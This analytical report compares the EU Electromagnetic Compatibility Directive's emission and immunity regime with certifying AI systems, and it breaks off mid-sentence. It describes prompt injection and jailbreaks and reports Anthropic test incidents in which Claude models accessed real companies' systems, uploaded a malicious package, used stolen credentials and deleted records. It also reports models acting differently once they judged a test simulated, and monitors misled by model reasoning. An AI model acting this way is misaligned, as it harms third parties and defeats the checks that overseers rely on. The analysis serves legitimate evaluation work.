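# The EU's Electromagnetic Compatibility Directive as a Model for Certifying AI Systems Against Attack

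## Electromagnetic compatibility and the Directive of 1989

Electromagnetic compatibility, or EMC, is the ability of electrical equipment to work properly in its surroundings without disturbing other equipment there. A European directive of 1989 made it a condition of sale. Under that law and its successors, manufacturers must limit the electrical noise a product emits and build it to tolerate a certain amount of noise from outside. For most products, the manufacturer then signs a statement that the product meets both requirements, and public authorities check some of the goods on sale.

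Artificial intelligence raises a roughly similar problem. The outputs of AI systems can do harm, and their inputs can come from people who want them to fail. Whether the European scheme could serve as a model for certifying such systems depends on how its parts work, and above all on how the duty to limit electromagnetic disturbance fits with the duty to have adequate immunity to it.

### A refrigerator and a radio

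When a refrigerator's thermostat switches off the compressor, a small spark jumps across the opening contact and gives off energy over a wide band of radio frequencies. Some of that energy runs along the mains wiring, which also acts as an aerial and radiates part of it into the room. A nearby radio amplifies the burst together with the broadcast, and the listener hears a click. An electric drill causes a buzz instead, because it sparks continually as its motor turns.

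*Council Directive 76/889/EEC* (1976), an early law on interference from household appliances, makes this distinction between "buzz" and "click". It defines a click as lasting no more than 200 milliseconds. Refrigerators have a separate counting rule because two of their contacts may operate one after the other. Besides causing interference, a newer refrigerator with an electronic control board may itself malfunction when something else on the circuit produces a large enough burst.

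The general law came thirteen years later. Article 1 of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 89/336/EEC* (1989) defines the terms. A disturbance is "any electromagnetic phenomenon which may degrade the performance" of a device or system, including noise, unwanted signals and changes in the medium through which signals travel. Immunity is the ability to perform "without degradation of quality" while a disturbance is present. Compatibility is the ability both to function satisfactorily in an environment and to do so "without introducing intolerable electromagnetic disturbances to anything in that environment".

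Article 1 does not define emission. Engineers use the word for the disturbance that a product puts out, and an emission limit is the most it may put out when measured by a fixed method. Article 1 does define disturbance, entirely by its effect. Read literally, that definition covers a deliberate jamming signal as well as the interference from a thermostat. The duties that the Council based on it are worded more narrowly.

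### From radio reception to trade law

Broadcasting made interference a public problem. *The early history of radio interference* (Jackson, 1987) names two motives for the first international work: the need to protect reception, and the realisation that countries with different controls might block one another's goods. *History of CISPR*, an article in the magazine In Compliance by Donald Heirman and Manfred Stecher, both officers of that committee, reports that interested organisations held a conference in Paris in 1933 and agreed to form a joint committee, which first met in June 1934. Six national committees of the IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, sent representatives, as did the broadcasters, electricity producers and railways.

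The committee is called CISPR, from the French for International Special Committee on Radio Interference, and it still writes the measurement methods and limits. At its first meeting it founded one subcommittee for limits and another for measuring methods. According to Jackson, the members agreed fairly quickly on how to measure but took longer to agree on limits. In Compliance reports that CISPR had twelve copies of its first standard receiver ready by 1939, but when different countries measured a standard electric motor, their results varied by a disappointing amount.

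Immunity standards came much later. CISPR published the first international immunity standard for a commercial product, covering radio and television receivers, in 1985, more than fifty years after that first meeting. Its immunity standards for household appliances and information technology equipment followed in 1997. These dates matter when EMC is used as a precedent for AI, because immunity is the part of the regime that most resembles resistance to attack, and it is much newer than the part covering emissions.

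European lawmakers also began by regulating only emissions, the radio interference that a product causes. In November 1976 the Council adopted the directive on appliances and a companion, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 76/890/EEC* (1976), on fluorescent lights. Neither required products to withstand interference. The stated reason for both was trade. Most member states had compulsory rules on interference, but the rules differed, so makers of fluorescent lights had to vary their products by country of destination.

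The drafts had gone to the European Parliament. Armengaud's *Report drawn up on behalf of the Legal Affairs Committee* (1973) explained that the Commission planned four directives, each for its own category of product, because it had found it technically impossible to write one text general enough for all equipment that causes interference. The technical annexes largely followed CISPR's recommendations. Armengaud's committee accepted that the manufacturer or importer should vouch for the product. But with so much responsibility on private parties, it thought member states should test goods at random after sale, and it drafted an article to that effect. The text that the Council adopted in 1976 has no such article, though governments could still act on suspicion. In Ireland, for instance, *S.I. No. 170/1979* (Irish Statute Book, 1979) gave officials powers to take samples and made an untrue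 statement of conformity an offence, with a fine of up to £500.

In 1989 the Council of the European Communities made the trade argument again, more candidly. It conceded that national rules on disturbance and immunity did not necessarily give people different levels of protection, but said that "by their disparity" they hindered trade. The new Directive therefore replaced the national requirements with common ones and forbade member states to keep out complying products on EMC grounds. It aimed to open a market without lowering existing protection, which is a more modest goal than making equipment as robust as possible.

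### Two duties that depend on each other

Article 4 sets out the Directive's central requirements. Under point (a), the disturbance an apparatus generates must not exceed "a level allowing" radio, telecommunications and other equipment "to operate as intended". Under point (b), the apparatus must have "an adequate level of intrinsic immunity" so that it too can operate as intended.

A manufacturer cannot determine from point (b) alone what is "adequate", because that depends on the level of disturbance in the surroundings. Annex III adds that apparatus should have enough immunity for its usual working environment, taking into account "the levels of disturbance generated by apparatus complying with the standards".

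In a kitchen, the standards limit the electromagnetic disturbance that a refrigerator or drill may emit. Engineers estimate how much of it will reach a radio at ordinary distances and along ordinary wiring, and the radio must keep working at that level, with some margin. If the standards committee raises the emission limit, radios need more shielding. Each product's emission limit thus helps determine how much disturbance all the other products must tolerate. To coordinate emission and immunity requirements, standards writers use a compatibility level, a reference level of disturbance for a given environment, and place emission limits below it and immunity levels above it.

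The annex also lists twelve kinds of equipment whose use no product may hinder, including medical apparatus, telecommunications networks, household appliances and fluorescent lamps. In 1976 the law had covered fluorescent lamps only as sources of interference, but the Council's 1989 Directive also protected them from it.

Somebody still has to decide how to divide the work between the source and the victim, and that decision is not purely technical. The recitals of the current law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/30/EU* (2014), use telecommunications and power networks as an example. Equipment makers should build devices that do not degrade the network, and network operators should build networks sturdy enough that equipment makers do not carry a disproportionate burden.

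One weakness of this arrangement is that a product's immunity is adequate only if its neighbours comply. A noisy product that slips past the rules interferes with nearby reception and also undermines the estimate used to set every other product's immunity level. Products that comply can still cause interference. CISPR's *Strategic Business Plan* (2022) lists among its future tasks cases where several products together cause interference although none does so alone. The scheme has allowed local exceptions from the start. The 1976 directives let member states demand extra suppression where a complying appliance had caused interference, and the 1989 text allowed special measures to fix a problem at a particular site.

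### What the law leaves to the standards

The 1989 Directive contains no emission limit in volts and no immunity level, whereas the Council's 1976 appliance directive had an annex of measuring procedures and limits for frequencies from 0.15 to 300 megahertz. By leaving the numbers out, the Council was able to write the single general text that the Commission had thought impossible in the early 1970s. In *A Guide to the EU Directive on Electromagnetic Compatibility*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Delaney and van de Zande (2001) point out that the Directive was unusual because it addressed a particular hazard wherever it occurred, while other European product laws of the period covered a family of goods, such as toys.

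The numbers come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. In 1989 the body in charge was CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards. The Council of the European Communities described such standards as the work of private bodies and insisted that they remain non-binding. They matter all the same, because a product that follows them enjoys a presumption of conformity: authorities assume that it meets the requirements which the standard covers. (How a manufacturer declares conformity, and what happens when it departs from the standards, is a subject of its own.)

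To support the Directive, CENELEC has aligned most of its EMC standards with those of CISPR, an IEC committee. CISPR writes emission limits and the methods for measuring them, and it sets the test levels for immunity in its product standards. Another IEC committee, TC 77, maintains the basic methods for immunity testing. An engineer checking whether a refrigerator passes therefore works mostly from a CISPR-derived standard and rarely consults the law itself.

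This division has worked well over time. CISPR now covers the protection of radio reception from 9 kilohertz to 400 gigahertz, with an upper end more than a thousand times the ceiling of the 1976 limits, and the legislature did not have to rewrite the two duties for each extension. The drawback is that much public protection depends on committee documents that may be wrong. The 1989 text provides for such errors. A member state that takes a product off the market must report the reason, and one of the listed reasons is a shortcoming in the standard itself.

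### The wording in force today

Member states were originally to apply the Directive from January 1992, but the transition took longer, and Delaney and van de Zande say it applied from 1 January 1996. Directive 2004/108/EC replaced it, and the 2014 Directive replaced that one with effect from 20 April 2016. The last change was mostly administrative. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Document on the Electromagnetic Compatibility Directive Transition* treats the scope, essential requirements and conformity procedure as unchanged from 2004.

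In the present wording, the European Parliament and Council require manufacturers to design equipment, with regard to the state of the art, so that:

- the disturbance it generates "does not exceed the level above which" radio, telecommunications or other equipment "cannot operate as intended";
- it can cope with "the electromagnetic disturbance to be expected in its intended use" well enough to go on working "without unacceptable degradation".

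The new text drops the sentence from Annex III, but the word "expected" keeps much of its meaning, because the disturbance to be expected depends largely on what nearby equipment may emit. The new text is also more explicit that equipment may degrade a little, provided the degradation is acceptable, and the immunity tests turn that allowance into graded pass rules. Both duties apply to equipment that people install, maintain and use for its intended purpose.

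The EMC Directive does not regulate safety, which other laws cover. The European Commission interprets the Directive's phrase "presents a risk" as meaning a risk of electromagnetic disturbance. A typical case is a badly suppressed drill that ruins a broadcast. The exclusion of safety matters for any comparison with AI, because much of the concern about AI is about injury, crime and loss.

### The terms on the AI side

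An AI system's closest equivalent to an emission is a harmful output, such as usable instructions for a serious crime or a destructive command sent to another computer. On the receiving side, an adversarial input is one that someone has designed to make the system fail. Two kinds come up constantly with language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. In a jailbreak, a user finds an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, material that the model reads while working contains hostile instructions, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For example, an assistant that sorts someone's email might open a stranger's message and follow instructions in it to send the stranger private files. Misuse is broader than either and covers any user who uses a system to cause harm, including one who doesn't need to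 trick the system because it does as asked.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection do not correspond neatly to emission and immunity. In a successful jailbreak, the system both fails to withstand an input and produces a harmful output, and its own user is responsible. Prompt injection more closely resembles interference with a kitchen radio, because the source is outside and the owner is not at fault. But Annex III could tie immunity to the disturbance produced by complying apparatus because most sources of interference were products covered by the same law. Some of what an AI agent reads will come from other AI systems, which a regulator could in principle hold to a limit, but a stranger who writes a hostile email makes no declaration of conformity.

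The comparison therefore has to consider emission limits, immunity tests, self-declaration and market inspection separately, to establish whether each could do for AI systems what it does for refrigerators and, if not, what would have to replace it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, but the evidence for this is only one search, and similar work may exist under another name.

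## Emission limits and their counterpart in AI outputs

CISPR publishes the emission limits for computers, televisions and other multimedia equipment, along with the method of measurement, in CISPR 32. The European version is EN 55032. A regulator who wanted an emission limit for AI systems would have to settle most of the same details.

### Testing a computer

*Radiated Emissions Testing*, an article in the trade magazine Interference Technology, describes how a laboratory tests a computer's emissions. The laboratory puts the computer on a turntable with the equipment it needs to run, such as a monitor and cables, and loads software that exercises all of it. Technicians then rearrange the units and cables until they find the layout that radiates most, and use that layout for the final test.

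The final test takes place on an open field site or in a semi-anechoic chamber, a shielded room with absorbent walls. Where space allows, the antenna stands 10 metres from the edge of the equipment. The laboratory rotates the equipment through a full circle on a turntable and moves the antenna between 1 and 4 metres above the ground, once with the antenna horizontal and once with it vertical. Equipment radiates unevenly, so a single reading from the front could miss a strong emission from the back.

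The receiver registers a voltage, whereas the limit is a field strength. The laboratory converts one into the other:

field strength = receiver voltage + cable loss − amplifier gain + antenna factor

Every term is in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 20 dB is a factor of ten in voltage or field strength. Suppose the receiver reads 34, the cable loses 2, the amplifier adds 25 and the antenna factor is 17. The field is then 28 dBµV/m (decibels above one microvolt per metre), or about 25 microvolts per metre.

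Standard-setters also choose how the receiver turns a burst of noise into one reading. Up to 1,000 MHz, CISPR's limits assume a quasi-peak detector, a circuit whose reading depends on both how strong pulses are and how often they repeat. An occasional click annoys a radio listener less than a steady buzz of the same peak strength, so the click gets a lower reading. Medler (2008), in *Experience with the RMS-Average detector*, calls the quasi-peak detector "a simulation of the radio receiver plus the listener".

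ETSI (2015), the European telecommunications standards institute, and IB-Lenhardt's *EN 55032 (CISPR 32)* give these quasi-peak limits:

| Frequency | Quantity | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15–0.5 MHz | voltage on the mains cable | 79 dBµV | 66 falling to 56 dBµV |
| 0.5–5 MHz | voltage on the mains cable | 73 dBµV | 56 dBµV |
| 5–30 MHz | voltage on the mains cable | 73 dBµV | 60 dBµV |
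| 30–230 MHz | field at 10 m | 40 dBµV/m | 30 dBµV/m |
| 230–1,000 MHz | field at 10 m | 47 dBµV/m | 37 dBµV/m |

Class B is for equipment that people will mainly use at home. Other equipment may meet the looser Class A limits, which allow about three times the field strength, but its instructions must warn that it may cause radio interference in a residential environment. The standard before EN 55032 defined a domestic environment as one where somebody may be using a radio or television within 10 metres. The limits are 10 dB higher when a laboratory measures at 3 metres instead of 10, because the field is stronger close up. Rohde & Schwarz's *Keeping Up with Changes to EMI Test* (2021) reports that CISPR relaxed the limits between 1 and 3 GHz by 4 dB in October 2019, so older tables for that band are out of date.

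Because no laboratory measures perfectly, the standard requires each one to calculate its measurement uncertainty and compare it with a reference value that any competent laboratory should be able to meet. If its uncertainty is no larger than the reference value, the laboratory compares its readings directly with the limit. If its uncertainty is larger by, say, 1 dB, it first adds 1 dB to every reading. A product that measures exactly at the limit in a laboratory that meets the reference value therefore passes, even though its true emission may be slightly above the limit.

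### Where the limits come from

CISPR starts from the radio that needs protecting and works back to the product. *Specification for radio disturbance and immunity measuring apparatus and methods* (2025) sets out the current model. The model first takes the weakest broadcast signal that listeners should still be able to receive and subtracts the protection ratio, which is the margin by which the signal must exceed the noise. The result is the strongest interference the receiver can tolerate. With invented round numbers, a signal of 50 dBµV/m and a protection ratio of 20 dB allow 30 dBµV/m of interference at the receiver's antenna.

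The next step is to choose a protection distance between source and receiver. If that distance is 10 metres and the laboratory also measures at 10 metres, the worst-case limit is 30 dBµV/m. If the two distances differ, a formula converts the limit from one to the other.

A worst-case limit is often stricter than it needs to be, because a neighbour hears interference only if the product is running while they are listening, emits on the frequency they have tuned to, and is near enough, without too many walls between. Under the model, committees can raise the limit to reflect the probability of such conditions. CISPR concedes that each adjustment makes interference more likely, and says the intention is to avoid a significant increase in actual cases. If a committee cannot estimate a probability, it can set it to 1, so that factor does not relax the limit. The model excludes non-technical considerations,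 although these may still influence the limit CISPR publishes.

Some of the model's inputs are old field measurements. Its previous edition, CISPR (2007), reprinted values from the 1960s for how much noise passes from mains wiring into receivers.

Complaints of interference provide a check on these estimates. In another part of the same specification, CISPR (2024) explains how national authorities should collect complaints and trace their causes. A complaint traced to a defective appliance or poor broadcast coverage is weak evidence about the limits. But if the source is a product that meets the standard and is in normal use, the limit or the test method may be wrong, which is why CISPR calls the statistics a "feedback loop". This feedback is getting weaker because people find interference harder to recognise on digital services than on analogue television, and a heading in an annex refers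 to the loss of "a precious indicator".

### The 80/80 rule

A manufacturer may test a handful of units and sell a million, though no two units emit exactly the same amount. For mass-produced goods, CISPR (2004) defines a limit as requiring at least 80% of units to comply, with at least 80% confidence. CENELEC adopted the rule for emissions as a European standard, *Electromagnetic compatibility* (2022).

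The usual test takes at least five units and requires that

x̄ + kS ≤ L

where x̄ is the average of the readings in decibels, S is their standard deviation (with n − 1 in the denominator), L is the limit, and k is a constant that depends on the number of units. For five units k is 1.52. Recalculating it from the non-central t-distribution, on which CISPR bases it, gives 1.51, so the published figure is sound and errs slightly towards caution. The confidence level means roughly this: if exactly 80% of a product's units complied, five units picked at random would fail the test about four times in five.

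For example, if five units of a home computer have mains noise of 52, 52, 53, 54 and 54 dBµV at around 1 MHz, the average is 53 and the standard deviation is 1. The left-hand side is then 53 + 1.52 × 1 = 54.5, which is below the Class B limit of 56, so the product passes.

If one of the computers were quieter, so that the readings were 44, 52, 53, 54 and 54, the average would fall to 51.4, but the standard deviation would rise to 4.2 and the left-hand side to 57.8. The product would fail, although every unit is below the limit and none has become noisier. CISPR acknowledges this fault and lets the maker apply a different test to the same five units, in which every reading must be at least 1.5 dB below the limit. The product would pass this test because its highest reading, 54, is below the threshold of 54.5.

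Another version covers pass-or-fail results. It allows no units over the limit in a sample of seven and one in a sample of fourteen. If 80% of all units comply, the chance that seven random ones all do is 0.8 to the seventh power, or 21%, so seven passes give 79% confidence, just under the target.

The rule allows up to a fifth of the units to exceed the limit, and CISPR's stated aim is only that "the majority of the appliances" should not cause interference. That tolerance is defensible when the harm is a disrupted broadcast.

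For AI, the statistical test should sample uses of a model. Every copy of a model is the same file, so testing five copies would be pointless. Outputs vary because inputs differ and because most models choose their words with some randomness. The same pass-or-fail arithmetic applies, but a rule that let a fifth of uses produce a harmful output would be useless.

### What an AI system puts out

A chatbot produces text, which is usually read by the person who asked for it. Other systems produce decisions, such as a ranking of job applicants. Agents, which are models that operate software on their own, also take actions on computers that may belong to strangers. Harm from decisions and actions is more like a refrigerator interfering with a neighbour's radio than harm from text is, because the person harmed never used the system.

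In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its similarly named fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

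These incidents are better examples of emission than of failed immunity, because nobody had tricked the models. But they don't represent ordinary use well, because the task was an attack exercise and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack.

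Anthropic then did something like an emission test. It built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and counted how often each model took a severely harmful action. Claude Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Because the conditions were fixed, these rates can be compared, as a limit requires.

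One difficulty with treating these results as emission measurements is that a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, whereas a computer radiates the same way in a semi-anechoic chamber as in an office. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

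Finding the worst case is also harder for an AI system. An EMC laboratory can rotate a product through 360 degrees and be fairly sure it has missed little. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe, because the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. It has since added one. This correction came after the misbehaviour, just as corrections through CISPR's complaint loop come after the interference.

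### A benchmark for harmful answers

For text, the nearest thing to an emission standard is AILuminate, a family of benchmarks from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium whose working group includes AI developers, universities and public bodies. Participation is voluntary. The paper that introduced it, *AILuminate*, lists twelve categories of hazard:

- violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation;
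- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm;
- intellectual property, privacy and defamation;
- hate, sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law.

According to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, the first full version of the benchmark has 24,000 prompts. Half are public, for practice, and half are secret, for the official test. A developer who knew the official prompts could train a model to handle those and little else. CISPR tests don't need secrecy, since a filter that reduces a computer's emissions in the test chamber will generally reduce them at home too.

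The tester sends the prompts to a system and records the answers, and a set of specialised AI models judges which answers violate a written standard. The percentage of violations determines a grade of Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent, both overall and for each hazard, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 prompts across the whole family and 109 models benchmarked by 2026.

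Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned ratings of "Very Good" or "Good" under standard use, but all the models tested did worse against jailbreaks.

AILuminate's grades are relative. MLCommons says a good grade indicates risk as low as, or lower than, that of a reference group of accessible models, and does not mean that a system is free of risk. CISPR limits, by contrast, are based on how much noise a radio can tolerate. If the whole reference group gave too many harmful answers, a model could get a respectable grade by matching the group. This reflects a gap in knowledge more than a flaw in the benchmark, because nobody has an equivalent of the protection ratio for people who read harmful text.

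### Measuring without a physical unit

Measuring emissions involves judgement, as does deciding whether an AI output is harmful. Field strength is a physical quantity, but the quasi-peak detector weights its readings by a judgement about what annoys a listener. Medler measured mains noise from information technology equipment at 32 frequencies with that detector and with a newer one designed around digital radio. For the same noise, the quasi-peak readings were 7.2 dB higher on average, which is more than double the voltage. CISPR noted in a standard as early as 1972 that another type of meter might be more accurate, but Medler says the committee kept the existing one mainly for continuity.

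So a fixed stand-in for human judgement can support a workable limit even if it is slightly wrong. An AI grader could be such a stand-in if everyone used the same version. It is worse than the detector because of the size of its errors when violations are rare. MLCommons warns of "considerable variance" in its results, partly because the prompts are a sample of endless possible ones and partly because automatic graders apply subjective criteria.

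Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and misses 20% of harmful ones. These error rates are invented, but they would be respectable. Of 12,000 answers from each of two models, 120 of the first model's are harmful and 12 of the second's. The grader flags about 215 answers from the first model and 130 from the second. The first model gives ten times as many harmful answers but gets less than twice as many flags, because nearly all of the second model's flags are false alarms.

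Correcting for the grader's error rates is possible in principle, but it requires knowing them precisely. If the true false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, there would be 12 more flags, as many as the second model's real violations. Having people read the 130 flagged answers is cheaper and removes the false alarms, but it doesn't find the two or three harmful answers that the grader missed among the other 11,870.

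A standard could handle grader error the way CISPR handles measurement uncertainty, by setting a maximum error and requiring any laboratory with a worse grader to add the excess to its result. This would work tolerably for chat answers but less well for long agent runs, where the model's own reasoning can mislead the grader. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and they would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

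The harm a text can do also depends on who reads it. The lethal dose of a common medicine is routine information for a nurse but dangerous for someone considering suicide, and a chatbot often cannot tell which of them is asking. CISPR faces a similar problem, since the same computer may stand beside a sensitive receiver or in an empty house, and it handles this by estimating probabilities. A regulator could try to estimate how likely it is that a reader of a chatbot's answer has bad intentions, lacks another source and goes on to act. Radio engineers can take their inputs from an international database of radio services and correct them using complaints. For harmful text, the estimates would be mostly guesswork and hard to correct, because someone who has used a chatbot's answer to commit a crime will not report it.

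Actions are easier to judge because whether one occurred does not depend on a reader's interpretation. System logs can often show, for example, whether an agent deleted a stranger's records. If emission limits can work for AI at all, they can probably work for a short list of such actions.

### What a clean result proves

Imagine that a system gets through 10,000 test prompts without one harmful output, and that the grading is perfect. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same calculation as for the seven units above. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

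(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

When a test finds no harmful outputs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on their rate at about 3 divided by the number of prompts. For 10,000 prompts, the bound is about 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 300,000 harmful outputs over a billion uses like those tested. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot establish that. At CISPR's 80% confidence, the bound would be about 160,000. If the grader misses a fifth of harmful outputs, the 95% bound rises from 300,000 to 375,000.

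300,000 such outputs might be tolerable if they were mildly defamatory sentences, but not if they were usable instructions for a weapon. A single pass mark across AILuminate's twelve hazards would therefore make little sense, and a regulator would have to require larger tests for more serious harms. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses takes about three million prompts without a failure. Automatic grading could handle that many (Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts when it searched for further incidents), but it is far more than people could check by hand.

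The condition "like those tested" is harder to meet. MLCommons says its prompts "are not real prompts", though research and industry experience informed them. They ask for hazardous material far more often than ordinary users do, so the failure rate on them may well overstate the rate in everyday traffic. They are also single questions, a limitation that MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* acknowledges, so the bound does not cover longer exchanges. The runs in which Claude models entered real companies' systems lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours each, and safe answers to single questions, however many, would not have bounded the failure rate in such runs.

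## How immunity levels are set and tested

An emission test measures the electromagnetic disturbance a product gives off, whereas in an immunity test the laboratory exposes the product to disturbance, by a fixed method and at a fixed strength, and checks whether it keeps working. Someone has to choose that strength, because no product can withstand every disturbance. According to the European Commission's *Guide for the EMCD (Directive 2014/30/EU)* (2018), the Directive does not aim at absolute protection, such as "zero emission level or total immunity".

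The IEC 61000-4 series describes how to carry out each test and lists a range of test levels. The committees that write the IEC 61000-6 series, or the standards for particular kinds of product, then choose from those levels.

### What the laboratory applies

A person who has walked across a carpet can carry several thousand volts and discharge them into the next metal object they touch. IEC 61000-4-2 simulates this discharge with a generator containing a 150-picofarad capacitor and a 330-ohm resistor. Academy of EMC's *EMC Standards* explains that the resistor represents a human body holding something metallic, such as a key. The technician touches the generator to metal parts that a user can reach and to metal plates beside the product. On plastic surfaces, the technician brings the tip close to see whether a spark jumps. The technician raises the voltage gradually to the required level,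 waiting at least a second between discharges. At 4,000 volts the capacitor holds only about a thousandth of a joule, but it delivers nearly all of that energy within a tenth of a microsecond, which is fast enough to disrupt a digital circuit.

IEC 61000-4-4 covers fast transients, also called bursts, which occur when a switch or relay interrupts a motor or a similar load. A typical source is a refrigerator thermostat that makes a radio click. The test generator sends packets of 75 very short pulses down the mains cable, one packet every 300 milliseconds. Pulses within a packet traditionally repeat at 5 kilohertz. Academy of EMC notes that 100 kilohertz is closer to reality, but product committees may choose either.

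A surge is slower than a burst and carries far more energy. It comes from switching in the power network or from nearby lightning, though the test in IEC 61000-4-5 does not cover a direct strike. The voltage rises in about 1.2 microseconds and takes 50 microseconds to fall to half its peak. The test generator has an internal resistance of only 2 ohms when it applies the surge between two mains conductors, so a 1,000-volt surge can drive up to 500 amperes through a product with no resistance.

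To test immunity to radio fields under IEC 61000-4-3, an engineer places the product in a shielded chamber, typically 3 metres from a transmitting antenna. The signal rises and falls in strength a thousand times a second, roughly as a voice transmission would. The engineer raises the frequency from 80 to 1,000 MHz in about 254 steps of 1%. Repeating this for four sides of the product and two orientations of the antenna gives about 2,000 combinations. These cover almost everything that a single steady transmitter in that band could do to the product, whereas nobody can sweep through the possible inputs of a language model in this way.

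Below 80 MHz, a product's cables pick up more of the disturbance than its case does, so the laboratory injects the disturbance into one cable at a time. Academy of EMC notes that this only approximates real life, where a field acts on all the cables at once. To test for voltage dips under IEC 61000-4-11, the laboratory abruptly cuts the mains voltage to 80%, 70% or 40% of its rated value, or to zero, for a set number of cycles.

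IEC 61000-6-1, the general immunity standard for homes, shops and offices, requires laboratories to test a product in whichever mode of normal use they expect to make it most susceptible (IEC, 2016). They must also vary the arrangement of the equipment to find its weakest configuration. But they apply the tests one at a time, so the standard does not cover an electrical burst that arrives while someone is using a phone beside the product. Safety engineers criticise the tests partly for this reason.

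### Performance criteria A, B and C

Before testing, the manufacturer has to describe what the product does and how much worse it may do it. The IEC gives three general rules:

- **Criterion A:** the product goes on operating as intended during and after the test, at or above a performance level that the manufacturer specifies.
- **Criterion B:** performance may degrade during the test, but the product must operate as intended afterwards. Its operating state and stored data must not change.
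- **Criterion C:** the product may stop working for a while, as long as it recovers by itself or the user can restore it with the controls.

A refrigerator with an electronic control board, set to 4 °C, illustrates the three criteria. (Actual refrigerators follow CISPR's immunity standard for household appliances, which also uses the letters A, B and C.) A radio field may last for hours, so criterion A applies, and the refrigerator has to keep the food at 4 °C throughout, within the manufacturer's specified tolerance. A static discharge is over almost at once, so criterion B applies, and the display may flicker when someone touches it. If the setting has changed to 8 °C afterwards, the refrigerator has failed, even though it seems to be running normally. For a five-second power interruption, the standard requires only criterion C. The refrigerator may then switch off until someone presses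 a button, and it passes even if the food spoils in the meantime.

The standard assigns a letter to each test, mostly according to how long the disturbance lasts and how much a user would put up with, so a product can't earn a better letter by performing well.

The manufacturer has some freedom because it specifies its product's performance level. The IEC limits that freedom in two ways. If the manufacturer specifies nothing, the laboratory may judge the product by its documentation and by what a user could reasonably expect. A product that becomes dangerous during a test fails, whatever its specification.

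Criterion B would be the most useful of the three for AI agents, mainly because of its rule against changes to stored data. An email assistant that deleted a message while briefly following a hostile instruction would fail, even if it then returned to its task and appeared to have recovered.

### Homes and factories

IEC 61000-6-1 sets immunity levels for homes, shops and offices, and IEC 61000-6-2 sets them for industry. The industrial levels in this table, except those for surge and interruption, appear in *EN 61000-6-2*, a summary of the European version by the test laboratory IB-Lenhardt.

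| Disturbance | Home | Factory | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static discharge, by contact / through air | 4 kV / 8 kV | 4 kV / 8 kV | B |
| Radio field, 80–1,000 MHz | 3 V/m | 10 V/m | A |
| Radio-frequency voltage on cables | 3 V | 10 V | A |
| Magnetic field at mains frequency | 3 A/m | 30 A/m | A |
| Bursts on the mains cable | 1 kV | 2 kV | B |
| Surge between mains conductors | 1 kV | 1 kV | B |
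| Interruption of about five seconds | zero volts | zero volts | C |

The differences between the home and industrial levels reflect the sources of interference in each place. A factory usually has its own transformer, which supplies large machines. The preview of the industrial standard in iTeh Standards' *Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC)* mentions frequent switching of heavy loads, high currents and industrial equipment that uses radio frequencies. The industrial tests therefore use stronger bursts and a magnetic field ten times as high. Static electricity comes from people, who carry as much of it at home as at work, so the discharge levels are the same. Electronic Design's *An Introduction to EN 61000-6-2* already lists these levels, 4 and 8 kilovolts, for the industrial standard of 1995.

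Emission limits, unlike immunity requirements, are stricter for homes than for factories. Home equipment may emit only about a third of the field strength allowed for factory equipment, but it may be about three times as sensitive to radio fields. An office printer installed in a steelworks is therefore unlikely to disturb radio reception there, but the printer itself may malfunction.

The IEC warns against confusing a location with its electromagnetic environment. The standard for homes also covers hospitals, data centres and railway stations, some of which can have much more electromagnetic noise than a flat. The IEC adds that the standard's levels do not cover extreme cases, which may occur anywhere "but with an extremely low probability of occurrence".

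### The compatibility level

That remark about probability reflects the statistical model behind immunity levels, which the IEC sets out in IEC 61000-1-1. If engineers measure a disturbance at many places and times, the readings spread around an average. The levels at which different products fail in testing also spread around an average. On a single axis, the disturbances form one hump and the products' immunity forms another, further to the right. Interference happens where the tails overlap, when an unusually strong disturbance reaches an unusually weak product.

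The compatibility level lies between the peaks of the disturbance and immunity distributions. By convention, the committees that write the 61000-2 series choose it so that the actual disturbance exceeds it in only a small share of cases, typically 5%. They leave a margin between this level and the immunity levels above it, and another between it and the emission limits below it. The lower margin has to be wide because disturbances from several products add up.

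Some invented numbers show what the margins achieve. Suppose that a disturbance averages 60 dBµV with a standard deviation of 6 dB, and that products fail at 81 dBµV on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5 dB. About 5% of disturbances exceed 70 dBµV, so 70 is the compatibility level, and fewer than 1% of products fail below it. When a random disturbance meets a random product, the product's immunity exceeds the disturbance by 21 dB on average, with a standard deviation of

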